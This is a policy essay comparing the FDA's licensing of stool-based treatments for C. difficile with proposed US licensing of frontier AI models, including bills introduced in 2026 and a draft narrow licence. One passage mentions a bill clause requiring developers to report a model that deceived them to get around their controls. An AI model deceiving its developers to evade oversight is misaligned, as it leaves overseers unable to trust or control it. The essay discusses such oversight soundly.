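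The FDA presented the evidence to a committee of outside experts on 22 September 2022. According to the FDA's *Summary Minutes 176th Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee* (2022), the committee voted 13 to 4 that the effectiveness data were adequate, and 12 to 4, with one abstention, that the safety data were adequate. Some members doubted the statistics because the trial was small. Others replied that even a modest benefit matters to patients whose other treatments have failed. Wang adds that members considered a licensed product better than the unlicensed stool already in use, but worried that few people of color had taken part. About 94% of those who received Rebyota were white.

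AI developers will probably want to borrow too, by counting tests of one model towards the approval of the next. Their argument would be weaker than Rebiotix's, because a new model is a different product and can usually do more than the last one. Borrowing might be reasonable for a lightly fine-tuned version, but the developer should then also report the new version's results separately, as the FDA's reviewers did for PUNCH CD3. The regulator should decide beforehand what it will do if a product clears only the lower bar.

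### Vowst's failed trial and ECOSPOR III

Vowst is much more heavily processed than Rebyota. Seres Therapeutics treats donated stool with ethanol, which kills most of the organisms but spares bacterial spores, and then packs the spores into capsules. This goes well beyond minimal processing, so a hospital couldn't have made the same product under the exemption.

A small early trial without a placebo gave encouraging results. But in 2016 a placebo-controlled phase 2 trial found no significant reduction in recurrences. The review *SER-109*, which uses Vowst's code name, describes two likely reasons:

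- The dose was probably too low. Bacteria from the capsules had established themselves better in the patients who stayed well.
- The trial had allowed diagnosis by PCR, a genetic test. Some people carry *C. difficile* harmlessly and have diarrhea for another reason. PCR can count them as infected, both when they enter a trial and when they appear to relapse.

Explanations are easy to find after a trial has failed, and the only convincing way to check them is another trial. For its phase 3 trial, ECOSPOR III, Seres raised the dose about tenfold and required a test for the toxin itself, at entry and whenever a patient seemed to have relapsed.

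ECOSPOR III ran from July 2017 to September 2020 at 56 sites in the United States and Canada, according to *The impact of an oral purified microbiome therapeutic on the gastrointestinal microbiome*. It enrolled 182 adults who had had at least three episodes within a year. After antibiotics had controlled their symptoms, participants took four capsules a day for three days (McGovern, Sims and colleagues, 2021, *Efficacy and Safety of Investigational Microbiome Drug SER-109*). Within eight weeks, about 12% of those on Vowst had relapsed, compared with about 40% on placebo. *Vowst’s FDA approval is a boon* gives the relative risk as 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.58).

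Seres recruited these patients in much the same years as Rebiotix, while the same unlicensed stool was available. Its trial produced a clear result with fewer patients because the effect was larger. A convincing trial was therefore still possible under the exemption, but the exemption made one much harder for a product with a modest effect.

### How many patients each product helps

The number needed to treat is how many people must receive a treatment for one more person to benefit. It equals 1 divided by the difference in risk with and without the treatment.

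| | Rebyota | Vowst |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrence with product | 29.4% | About 12% |
| Recurrence with placebo | 42.5% | About 40% |
| Difference | 13.1 points | About 28 points |
| Number needed to treat | About 8 | About 4 |
| Plausible range | 4 to 43 | 3 to 6 |

Rebyota's number needed to treat would be about 11 without the borrowed data. The range for Vowst was calculated by applying its relative risk to a 40% recurrence rate on placebo.

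Vowst may well be better than Rebyota, but showing that would take a trial that randomly assigned patients to one or the other. Vowst's effect looked twice as large, and the placebo groups relapsed at similar rates, but the two trials enrolled different patients. ECOSPOR III required three episodes, while PUNCH CD3 accepted two. About 73% of the patients in PUNCH CD3 entered on the basis of a PCR test, so some may never have had an active infection that Rebyota could stop from returning. The analyses also differed, since only Rebyota's used data from earlier patients.

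### Deaths and serious illness in the trials

In Rebyota's five prospective trials, 978 people received at least one dose; the FDA had asked for at least 600. Ferring's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, the product's official label, reports serious adverse events in 10.1% of people who received a single dose and 7.2% of those who received only placebo. Eighteen people died after receiving Rebyota, and none died after receiving only placebo.

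These figures look worse than they are. Of the 131 people originally assigned to placebo, 48 relapsed and then chose to receive Rebyota, which left 83 mostly healthier people in the placebo group. The researchers also observed Rebyota patients for a combined 404 years, compared with 42 for the placebo group. If people on placebo had died at the same rate, fewer than two deaths would have been expected, with about a 15% chance of none. One investigator thought Rebyota had possibly contributed to a death, but the FDA blamed that death on the patient's relapse. After reading the individual cases, the agency attributed no death or other serious event to Rebyota.

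By the rule of three, finding no serious harm among 978 people puts the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate at about 0.3%. The limit is higher for infections because some patients shared a donor, so their risks were not independent. Both placebo-controlled trials excluded people with inflammatory bowel disease.

Vowst has less safety data. *Integrated safety analysis of phase 3 studies for investigational microbiome therapeutic, SER-109* (Sims, Berenson and colleagues, 2023) combined data from ECOSPOR III and ECOSPOR IV, in which all 263 patients took Vowst. About 350 people took Vowst in the two trials, and researchers followed them for 24 weeks. They could easily have missed a harm that affected 1 patient in 500.

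### What the licences permit

Both products are licensed to prevent another episode in adults who have just taken antibiotics for a recurrent infection. Neither is licensed to treat an active infection. A patient should receive Rebyota only through the rectum, between 24 and 72 hours after the last antibiotic dose. Ferring (2025) has since sponsored a trial that delivered it by colonoscopy, without a comparison group, but the licence still does not cover that use.

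Stool varies so much that OpenBiome's founder had doubted whether his bank could meet the requirements for a licence. The FDA dealt with this by letting the product vary widely while strictly controlling the process. A dose of Rebyota may contain from 100 million to 50 billion live bacteria per millilitre, a 500-fold range. It must yield live *Bacteroides*, a common group of gut bacteria, and pass a test of microbial diversity. According to its label, nobody has established how Rebyota works.

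The controls on donors are much tighter. Each batch comes from a single donation, and some donations yield only one dose. The company tests every donation for 29 pathogens and keeps the batch frozen in quarantine until the donor has passed blood tests taken before and after the donation. If a patient falls ill, investigators can trace the dose to one donation. These controls address most of what went wrong in 2019 and 2020.

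The FDA inspected the Minnesota plant for five days in May 2022 and found nothing that required action. The FDA doesn't test batches itself before they go on sale. For the first three years, Ferring had to report every serious medical event within 15 days, even if the label already warned of it. It also had to file safety reports quarterly during that period and annually after that. Ferring planned a voluntary study of insurance claims to compare Rebyota patients with others.

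The advisory committee broadly supported further study of both safety and effectiveness after approval, but the follow-up terms Wang describes cover only safety. Nobody has to find out whether the true benefit is nearer to 2 points or 24, which seems a serious omission for a product that met only the lower threshold. A regulator that licenses an AI model on borderline evidence should make the missing study a condition of the licence.

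### CP101 and the products that dropped out

Finch Therapeutics developed CP101, a capsule of freeze-dried bacteria from whole stool. In its phase 2 trial of 198 patients, 74.5% of those on CP101 avoided a recurrence, compared with 61.5% on placebo. The 13-point difference is nearly the same as the estimate for Rebyota. The FDA gave CP101 fast-track and breakthrough status, and it had entered phase 3, according to *The Urgent Threat of Clostridioides difficile Infection*.

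Finch ended the phase 3 trial of CP101 in January 2023, less than two months after the FDA licensed Rebyota. It cited slow enrolment, difficulty raising money and what it considered unauthorised use of its intellectual property. Rebyota and Vowst were both licensed but CP101 never was, although it was the only one of the three to succeed in its first placebo-controlled trial.

This suggests that success on the route depended partly on money, not just on the quality of the product. Seres and Rebiotix could afford to fail once and try again. Rebiotix had the backing of Ferring, which bought it in 2018. Finch could not pay for the last step. A staged route for AI would probably also favor companies with enough money to survive a bad result, whether or not their models were safer.

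### Later trials of ordinary FMT

Two trials published before the licences suggested that FMT in capsules works well. One of them, *Effect of Oral Capsule– vs Colonoscopy-Delivered Fecal Microbiota Transplantation* (Kao, Roach and colleagues, 2017), compared the two methods in 116 adults, and 96.2% of patients in each group went 12 weeks without a recurrence. The trial had no placebo group, so it can't show how many would have stayed well without FMT.

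A Danish trial gave FMT or placebo capsules to people who had just finished antibiotics for a first or second infection. The researchers stopped the trial early, after 42 patients, according to NEJM Journal Watch. The infection had resolved in 19 of the 21 people on FMT, compared with 7 of the 21 on placebo.

The largest of the later trials, run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), found no benefit. CIDRAP's *VA trial finds no reduction in C diff recurrence* reports that it involved patients from 47 VA facilities. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 76 patients received FMT capsules and 77 received placebo. Recurrence or death within 56 days was 3 percentage points more common with FMT, with a confidence interval from 11.7 points less common to 17.7 points more common. The result is therefore compatible with a useful benefit, but not with one as large as the Danish trial found.

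SHEA's *New randomized trial poo poos FMT for recurrent C. difficile infection*, a summary from a society of hospital epidemiologists, suggests that the VA patients were too early in their illness to benefit. About 78% had relapsed only once. This explanation is plausible because people who relapse once often recover without further help. However, the Danish patients were at least as early in their illness and seemed to benefit greatly. The VA result deserves more weight because the Danish trial was very small and was stopped when its measured benefit was large, which tends to exaggerate an effect.

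FMT might also replace antibiotics altogether. In a Norwegian trial (Juul et al., 2025), 34 of 51 people given FMT for a first infection were cured without a relapse or further treatment, compared with 30 of 49 given vancomycin. The difference could easily be due to chance, but FMT did respectably for a treatment that doctors usually try last.

These results weaken the case for a broad exemption but don't eliminate it. The earlier estimate that OpenBiome's stool helped roughly 8,400 extra people recover assumed a benefit of 28 percentage points. With Rebyota's 13 points, the estimate falls to about 3,900, and if most of the patients had been like those in the VA trial, it could be close to zero. They probably weren't, because the exemption covered only infections that had resisted standard therapies, but the FDA never defined how many treatments had to fail. The VA trial is a good reason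 to set a minimum of two recurrences, the point at which clinical guidelines already recommend FMT. The Norwegian trial doesn't support the exemption as written, because a first infection hasn't yet resisted standard therapies. Doctors who want to use FMT for a first infection still need an IND.

### Why these products could be licensed

Both companies asked for permission to sell a product for preventing one disease in one group of patients. The FDA could therefore weigh a fairly definite benefit against the harms to the same patients. It didn't have to decide whether stool was safe in general or helped with colitis or obesity.

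The outcome was also easy to count once the companies used the right test, and eight weeks turned out to be long enough. Among patients in PUNCH CD3 who were well at eight weeks, 92% of those on Rebyota and 91% of those on placebo were still well at six months, so almost all of the difference between the groups had appeared by eight weeks. Nobody has shown anything similar for a frontier model, and a good result after eight weeks might be a poor guide to the following six months.

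The placebo was just as important. In the week after treatment, 94% of people on Rebyota reported at least one symptom, such as gas or cramps, but so did 97% of those on placebo. Without that comparison, the Rebyota figure would look alarming. AI testers can sometimes make a similar comparison by giving one group the model and another only a search engine. This works for measuring how much a model helps a novice with a dangerous task, but there is no control group for measuring the effect of a public release on everyone else.

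Finally, Ferring and Seres invested in trials because they expected to make money from a licence, which gave them a product they could sell with years of protection from copies. OpenBiome had treated far more patients than either company, but as a nonprofit supplying stool under the exemption, it had neither the capital nor much incentive to run a phase 3 trial. AI developers have plenty of capital and a strong commercial incentive, but at present they can earn revenue from their models without running such trials.

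## Licensing frontier AI models: the proposals and the objections

Since 2023 politicians and researchers have proposed requiring companies to get a licence before releasing a frontier model in the United States. By December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three bills that would let the government block a dangerous model. One of them would require developers to get approval before releasing any advanced model.

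### What a licence would contain

Approval regulation needs both required testing and the power to refuse the next step, but governments often have only the testing requirement. For example, an October 2023 executive order made some AI developers report their safety tests but gave officials no power to refuse a release.

When a regulator can refuse approval, companies run more tests and use the regulator's methods, because the regulator will usually want more evidence than they would have collected for themselves. Carpenter and Ezell also point out that drug companies make most of their profit from new products. Even a successful company therefore has to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge its next drug. This incentive should be at least as strong for AI developers, which release new models every few months.

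A licensing law would first have to settle who applies for the license. Under drug law, the sponsor that files the application does not have to be the company that discovered the molecule. For a frontier model, the developer is the natural applicant because it holds the weights and the training records. A business that adds powerful tools to the model could apply separately for its own system.

The applicant then has to submit evidence. Ferring had to show that Rebyota prevented recurrences and that its side effects were acceptable. An AI developer would probably submit the results of tests for dangerous abilities and of attempts to defeat the model's safeguards, along with a record of incidents during a trial. A government agency could judge this evidence itself or rely on private organisations. If it approves the model, the licence could specify who may use the model, which tools it may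 control and which safeguards must stay on.

The law also has to set out how the government can withdraw a licence. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants a "fair and clearly defined procedure" for prohibiting, restricting or pausing a model in the most serious cases. Since nobody can recall published weights, a regulator should demand much stronger evidence before it licenses an open-weight model.

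### Licensing proposals from 2023 to 2025

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke their licences. At the same hearing, the psychologist Gary Marcus called for an "FDA-like" system. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a short framework for a law. Under the framework, an independent body would license companies that developed advanced general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To keep the licence, a company would have to test its models before release, manage their risks and report harmful incidents.

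The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, made a more detailed proposal in *Safe before sale* (2023). It drew on the FDA's oversight of drugs and the riskiest medical devices, and argued that developers should have to prove a model's safety at several points in its life.

Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposed two main approval gates for only the largest AI projects, one before a large training run and one before deployment. The first gate could help prevent the theft of an unreleased model. But the regulator would have no model to test at that point, so it would have to judge the developer's plans, its security and its results from smaller models. That makes this permission more like an IND than a licence.

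Interest in licensing then faded. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts 2023, when OpenAI openly advocated licensing, with a later period when the federal government worried more about overregulation and opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI. Agreement formed around a requirement weaker than licensing, under which developers would publish safety frameworks explaining how they will manage severe risks.

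Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a more gradual approach in 2025. Their bill would have the government test advanced models before they reached the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Officials would then use the results to recommend certification procedures and licensing requirements to Congress, according to the text on congress.wiki. This order is sensible because it is hard to write a standard for tests that nobody has run. In September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

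### "Just like an FDA drug"

According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), the Trump administration dismissed concerns about the national security risks of AI for months, then changed its position after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. In May, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, went further than most of his colleagues and suggested releasing models only after they were proven safe, "just like an FDA drug". The White House backed away from the idea, and the executive order the president signed in June explicitly ruled out a mandatory licence.

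In his comparison, Hassett overstates what the FDA requires. The agency decides whether a product's benefits outweigh its risks for particular patients. It licensed Rebyota despite considerable doubt about how well the treatment worked, and it approves cancer drugs that it knows are toxic. If a law literally required developers to prove that a frontier model was safe, no model could pass.

The White House's retreat didn't end government control over releases, as Anthropic and OpenAI both found within weeks of the June order.

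### The July FRONTIER Act

On 23 July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act with four other House members. They took it from a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on LessWrong, notes that only seven weeks passed between the draft and the bill.

The July bill involved licences, but for the people who check developers and not for the models. According to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, duties would increase with the size of the developer:

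- Any company that had trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations would have to publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents.
- A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, measured over three years, would also need a published safety framework and a yearly audit.
- If its revenue exceeded $5 billion and its AI spending was at least $10 billion, it would have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess its handling of catastrophic risk continuously.

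A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model's development, internal use or deployment. The bill defined a catastrophe as an incident with at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. A provisional suspension order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The secretary would have to give the reasons for each order and the conditions for lifting it. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

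These terms would have settled most of the questions that members of Congress asked about the suspension of Fable 5. They also put the burden of proof on the government, because under the July bill a developer could release a model unless the secretary could justify stopping it. Under a licence, the developer has to justify the release. This difference matters most when the evidence is poor, as it usually is for catastrophic risks.

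Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for licensing verifiers and keeping detailed technical standards out of the law, since they would soon be out of date. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* defends the same choice, arguing that adequate tests don't exist yet and that private verifiers would attract money and talent to invent them. That may be true in a few years, but until then a licensed verifier would be as short of tests as a government one, and the developer would be its customer.

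Khan suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, the government could test their models faster and more independently than a new private industry could. That probably depends on how much the government is willing to pay its testers.

### The three bills of late 2026

According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Supporters of regulation were already divided over whether to override state laws. Bullock thought the Great American AI Act was the best federal proposal so far, but that it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws.

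By early December there were three other proposals, none of which would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*, written for the newsletter Transformer. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act, July | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
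|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Obernolte and Trahan | Trahan | Schiff | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
| Who assesses models or developers | Private verifiers | Private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Approval before release | No | No | Yes | Models must meet federal standards, and the commerce secretary can block release |
| State laws | Bars new state duties on the same subjects | Leaves stronger laws in place | Leaves stronger laws in place | Leaves stronger laws in place |

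Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he introduced on 3 December, is the only full licensing scheme of the three. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte led the July version but has not formally joined the revised one.

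Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Because Maloy is a Republican, the Act is the only bipartisan proposal of the three. She says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that companies should "show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use.

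The SAFE draft would regulate the development and internal use of models as well as their sale. Government evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally and again before release. CAISI could also limit how quickly a company increased its models' capabilities, and require human oversight of AI research. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against outsiders. This liability would give some protection to people who never agreed to take part in a trial, but only after they had been harmed.

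Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three, but criticise its timetable. The power to halt a model in an emergency would take effect almost at once, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If METR's trend continued over that period, the length of task that public models can manage would double five times, from 27 hours to about 860. The regulator would then apply its first standards to models very different from those SAFE was written for.

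All of these proposals will probably have to start again anyway, because unfinished bills die when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### Whether the bills exempt trials

An AI licensing law would need something like the IND so that developers could run trials before approval. Hashim and colleagues mention no exemption for research or trials in any of the three bills, and the summary of the July FRONTIER Act lists none. A summary might omit a short clause, but it would be unlikely to omit an exemption as large as the IND.

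The July bill had less need of one, since developers could release models without approval. It did make a small allowance for testing. Companies would have to report a model that deceived them to get around their controls, unless it did so in an evaluation designed to look for such behavior.

MONITOR would need a clearer rule on what counts as a release. Suppose a developer gives an unapproved model to 50 outside organisations for testing. If that counts as a release, the developer can't collect the evidence it needs for approval. If it doesn't, the developer might give the model to 5,000 paying customers and call them testers, much as Merrell gave thalidomide to a thousand doctors and called it testing. Congress could avoid both results by exempting trials that have a protocol, a limit on users and a duty to report incidents.

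Under SAFE, the question would arise even earlier. Developers learn a lot about a new model by letting their own staff use it, so the law should distinguish supervised experiments from using the model on the company's own code.

### Carpenter and Ezell's verdict

In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell concluded that approval regulation would suit frontier AI poorly if a government "simplistically applied" the drug model. They thought the right conditions might not exist yet, but explicitly declined to call this an "impossibility result".

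Besides the lack of large samples and well-defined risks, the main objection is that licensing would be hard to enforce. A secret drug trial is difficult to run because it involves hospitals and doctors, and insurers won't normally pay for an unapproved drug, but an AI developer can test and change a model in private. Data centre operators might notice a large training run because of the computing power it uses, but fine-tuning uses much less.

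Even the FDA has trouble enforcing its conditions. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, whose manufacturers had made 85 commitments to study them further. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled only 26. Banking regulators keep a much closer watch, but this takes a large staff. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

Carpenter and Ezell suggest that governments could start with lighter rules and learn from them. Drug regulation developed this way. A 1906 law let the government act against most drugs only after they were on sale. The government began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and required proof of effectiveness from 1962. An AI regulator could similarly use registration and incident reporting to learn which tests predict harm.

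This is good advice for harms that are frequent and limited, but it is much less reassuring for catastrophes. Carpenter and Ezell admit that the worst outcomes might be hard to recover from. Each major step in drug law also followed a crisis, and the process took most of a century.

### Weighing benefits without an indication

Unlike Rebyota, a general-purpose model has no single use to weigh its risks against. It might help one person write a letter and another break into a bank.

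Under the July FRONTIER Act, verifiers would have checked whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's anticipated benefits to outweigh it. But a popular model's benefits are so large that they could outweigh almost any risk people consider unlikely.

Suppose a model is worth $10 billion a year to its users and has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, so the model easily passes a cost-benefit test. Now suppose nearly all of the danger comes from one function, the ability to attack computer systems without supervision, which accounts for only $200 million of the benefit. Judged separately, that function fails the test because its expected damage is nearly $1 billion a year.

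A regulator should assess each dangerous function separately and leave harmless ones, such as letter-writing, unregulated. But a developer can't always separate a model's functions cleanly. For example, a model that is good at repairing software usually also has much of the knowledge needed to attack it.

### The cost of delay

Slow reviews do harm with AI as well as with drugs. Delaying a drug can be worse for an individual than delaying a model, because a dying patient may have no alternative, while the model's users still have the previous version. But AI models improve much faster than most drugs.

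METR's trend gives a rough idea of how far a delay would set back public models. If every release came 30 days later, public models at any given time would manage tasks about 17% shorter than they otherwise could. A six-month delay would make the tasks about 68% shorter. A 30-day delay seems tolerable for a serious safety review, but six months would be hard to justify for models without dangerous functions.

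CAISI's limited staff is another reason to be selective. A law that required approval only for a few dangerous functions would be more realistic than one that required it for every new model.

### Who gains from the rules

Large companies can afford licences more easily than small ones. If a trial and an application cost $50 million, they would take up 0.5% of a $10 billion research budget but half of a $100 million one. Critics could reasonably be suspicious when OpenAI, already a leading developer, asked for licensing in 2023.

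The thresholds in the July FRONTIER Act exempted small developers, which would help, but spending is a poor measure of danger. A company with $4 billion in revenue would have been exempt from continuous verification even if its model was as capable as its larger rivals' models. The government could instead require the same evidence for every model with the same dangerous function, and subsidise the tests for small companies.

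Established companies may also use their influence to weaken the rules. On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even have made it harder to stop a dangerous model than under existing law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

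Private verification gives developers another way to influence oversight, because a verifier that depends on a developer for its income has a reason to be lenient. The July bill would have required Congress's auditors to report each year on whether the verifiers were independent. A safer arrangement would have the regulator choose the verifier and collect its fee from the developer.

### Favoritism and informal vetting

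One objection to licensing is that an official who can refuse a licence can also reward friends and punish critics. But Londoño, writing for the Cato Institute, says informal vetting may be worse than an FDA for AI, which weakens this objection to a statute. If officials can already delay a release with a phone call or a letter about exports, rejecting a licensing law doesn't remove their power.

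However, informal vetting affects only the releases that attract officials' attention, while a licensing law could give them power over every release. The law would be an improvement only if it limited that power. Written reasons, deadlines, court appeals and precise standards would help. Under a vague standard such as "acceptable", an official who dislikes a company can easily justify refusing it a license.

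The law should also stop officials from restricting models informally. The July FRONTIER Act would have made emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Without such a clause, a developer could win a licence and still receive a letter like the one Anthropic got in June. But officials could have avoided the clause by citing a different reason, such as foreign military intelligence.

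### Developers abroad

American licensing would not stop a developer in another country from training a dangerous model, and some companies might move abroad to avoid strict rules. A government can bar foreign companies from selling unlicensed AI services, as it does with drugs, but it can do little about model weights that anyone can download.

Carpenter and Ezell therefore think that international agreement matters more for AI than for medicines. They also give some grounds for optimism. Europe once had looser drug rules than the United States, but it moved towards the American approach, and many observers now consider European rules stricter. Economists might have expected the opposite, with American rules loosening in response to Europe's.

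A licence could be useful even if other countries do not adopt one in time. If a foreign developer is likely to publish an equally capable model in eight months, restricting the American one gives hospitals and software companies up to eight months to repair their systems. The delay helps only if some of them make those repairs.

### A draft of a narrow first licence

Suppose that a developer has finished a staged trial of a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. A first licence could read roughly as follows:

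1. **Use.** Customers may use the model to find and repair flaws in software that they own or have written permission to test. They must report any flaw in widely shared software to the people who maintain it, and keep it confidential until a repair is available.
2. **Product.** The licence covers one set of weights with a fixed list of tools and safeguards. The developer may make the changes in an approved change plan, and needs an amendment for anything else.
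3. **Users.** The developer may supply up to 5,000 organisations whose identity it has checked. They may not resell access.
4. **Safeguards.** The model works on isolated copies of software, without an internet connection. A person approves each repair. The developer suspends any account after three blocked requests for help with an attack.
5. **Reports.** The developer reports thefts, unauthorised access and successful ways around the safeguards within 72 hours. Every three months it reports the number of users, blocked requests and suspended accounts.
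6. **Suspension.** The regulator may suspend one function or the whole product. Its order must give reasons and state what the developer has to fix, and lapses after 45 days without a full written finding.
7. **Renewal.** The licence lasts 12 months. To renew it, the developer repeats the safety tests, including any new ones, and submits a study of the benefits.

The benefits can be measured because the use is narrow. If more than 5,000 organisations apply, the developer could choose at random which ones get access first, then compare how many serious flaws each group repairs. The FDA didn't require a study like this for Rebyota. Studies of other drugs have gone unfinished, which is a good reason to let the licence lapse if the developer doesn't deliver this one.

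The regulator would also have to decide how well the safeguards must work. Suppose that 20 of the 5,000 customers are fronts for attackers, and that each can keep trying until the developer has blocked three of its requests. If the safeguards block 99% of attempts, there is about a 45% chance that at least one attacker succeeds. If they block 99.9%, the chance falls to about 6%.

The licence should therefore require something close to 99.9%. By the rule of three, testers would need about 3,000 independent attempts without a success to support that figure. Several outside teams should share the work, because one team will tend to repeat the same ideas.

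If the regulator missed the renewal date, existing customers could keep their access for another 60 days, but the developer couldn't add new ones. This would protect hospitals in the middle of a repair and keep the product from spreading while nobody was checking it.

The developer would probably also want to sell the same model to the public as a general assistant, with the hacking function blocked. The law could allow this without licensing every ordinary use, but the safeguards would have to be much better. With 1,000 attackers among the public, each stopped after three blocked requests, a safeguard that blocks 99.9% of attempts would almost certainly fail at least once. To bring the chance of a failure back down to 6%, it would have to block about 99.998% of attempts, and testers would need to see it block some 150,000 in a row to show that it did.

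## Ending the exemption once a licensed product exists

The FDA published its final policy on fecal transplants on 29 November 2022 and licensed Rebyota the next day. The policy removed stool banks from the exemption immediately, but OpenBiome kept shipping stool for another 25 months. When it stopped, children and the sickest adults lost their main source of stool, and neither of the two products licensed by then covered them.

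### The end of banked stool

The new policy excluded stool banks, which had supplied most patients. The review *Fecal microbiota transplantation in chronic liver disease* cites a study of 259 people who had transplants between 2017 and 2019. OpenBiome supplied 67% of them and other banks supplied 24%. The other affected banks are hard to count because the FDA keeps no list of them.

*FDA finalizes enforcement policy for FMT treatments* (Eglovitch, 2022) reports that the agency received 145 comments on its draft and rejected those asking it to keep stool banks in the exemption. One came from Neil Stollman, a doctor in private practice in California, who doubted that he could manage an IND without research staff. He expected either to go back to finding a donor for each patient or to stop offering the treatment.

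OpenBiome responded to Rebyota's approval by announcing that it would "continue operating normally". Its *FDA Approval of Microbiome-Based Therapy Expands Access for Patients* explained that it was working with the FDA to bring its filings into line with the new policy. By then, the University of Minnesota was making OpenBiome's stool preparations. The American Gastroenterological Association's notice to doctors, *FDA approves first FMT therapy and issues guidance*, said that OpenBiome would operate under an IND. But in September 2024 OpenBiome thanked the FDA for "continuing to exercise enforcement discretion", so the agency had apparently kept tolerating a supplier that its written policy excluded.

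That tolerance ended in stages. On 9 September 2024 OpenBiome announced a voluntary suspension of distribution. Ten days later the FDA agreed that OpenBiome could continue until 31 October while preparing an IND application, and OpenBiome limited hospitals to ordering for patients they had already identified. According to OpenBiome's *Enforcement Discretion for Investigational FMT Extended for Severe and Fulminant CDI* (2024), the FDA then allowed shipments until 31 December, or until it cleared the proposed trial, but only for severe cases and fulminant ones, which quickly become life-threatening.

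OpenBiome promised to submit its application by 30 November. It stopped distributing stool on 31 December, "per final FDA decision", according to the *OpenBiome* entry in a Johns Hopkins guide to antibiotics (Dzintars, 2025). In *FMT Update & Future Directions*, a letter to doctors, OpenBiome announced staff cuts but didn't say what had happened to the application.

The bank had supplied 69,550 treatments by the end of 2023, and its final total was more than 72,000, according to O'Brien's *Announcing OpenBiome Foundation*. It therefore shipped about 6,000 treatments after the FDA formally excluded stool banks.

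In July 2025 OpenBiome became a foundation. It now helps hospitals set up their own programs, lobbies the FDA to restore the exemption for stool banks, and supports a randomised trial of powdered stool in hospitalised adults, according to OpenBiome's *C. diff Program*. Stool banks can still supply patients under INDs. Otherwise, patients need a hospital that prepares stool itself, and many hospitals don't. OHSU, Oregon's main academic hospital, tells doctors that it has no access to FMT and recommends Rebyota or Vowst to prevent recurrences (*C Diff (Clostridium Difficile)/Fecal Microbiota Transplant (FMT)*).

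### Prices and insurance

OpenBiome took in $6.9 million from product sales in 2023 and shipped 3,594 treatments, or about $1,900 per treatment. Rebyota's list price was $9,411 in January 2026, according to Ferring's *Information for Connecticut Prescribers and Pharmacists of Prescription Drugs* (2026). Vowst went on sale in 2023 at $17,500 a course.

Dividing each price by the treatment's measured benefit gives the cost of preventing one recurrence. The range for banked stool assumes a benefit between 13 points, the figure for Rebyota, and 28 points, the figure from the double-blind trial by Kelly and others.

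| | Price per treatment | Recurrences prevented per 100 patients | Product cost per recurrence prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banked stool | About $1,900 | 13 to 28 | $7,000 to $15,000 |
| Rebyota | $9,411 | 13 | About $72,000 |
| Vowst | $17,500 | 27 | About $64,000 |

These figures are rough because the trials enrolled different patients. They also leave out the cost of giving the treatment. Including it would narrow the gap, because doctors often delivered banked stool by colonoscopy, while Rebyota needs no sedation and patients swallow Vowst at home. A hospital that already had a bed and a colonoscopist for the patient would still have paid much less for banked stool.

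A patient's own bill could rise or fall. Insurers generally didn't pay for stool from banks, according to NEJM Clinician, so a patient with good insurance may pay less for Vowst than for the banked stool it replaced. But Khoruts describes insurance coverage of the licensed products as patchy, and thinks that this and high prices have limited their use.

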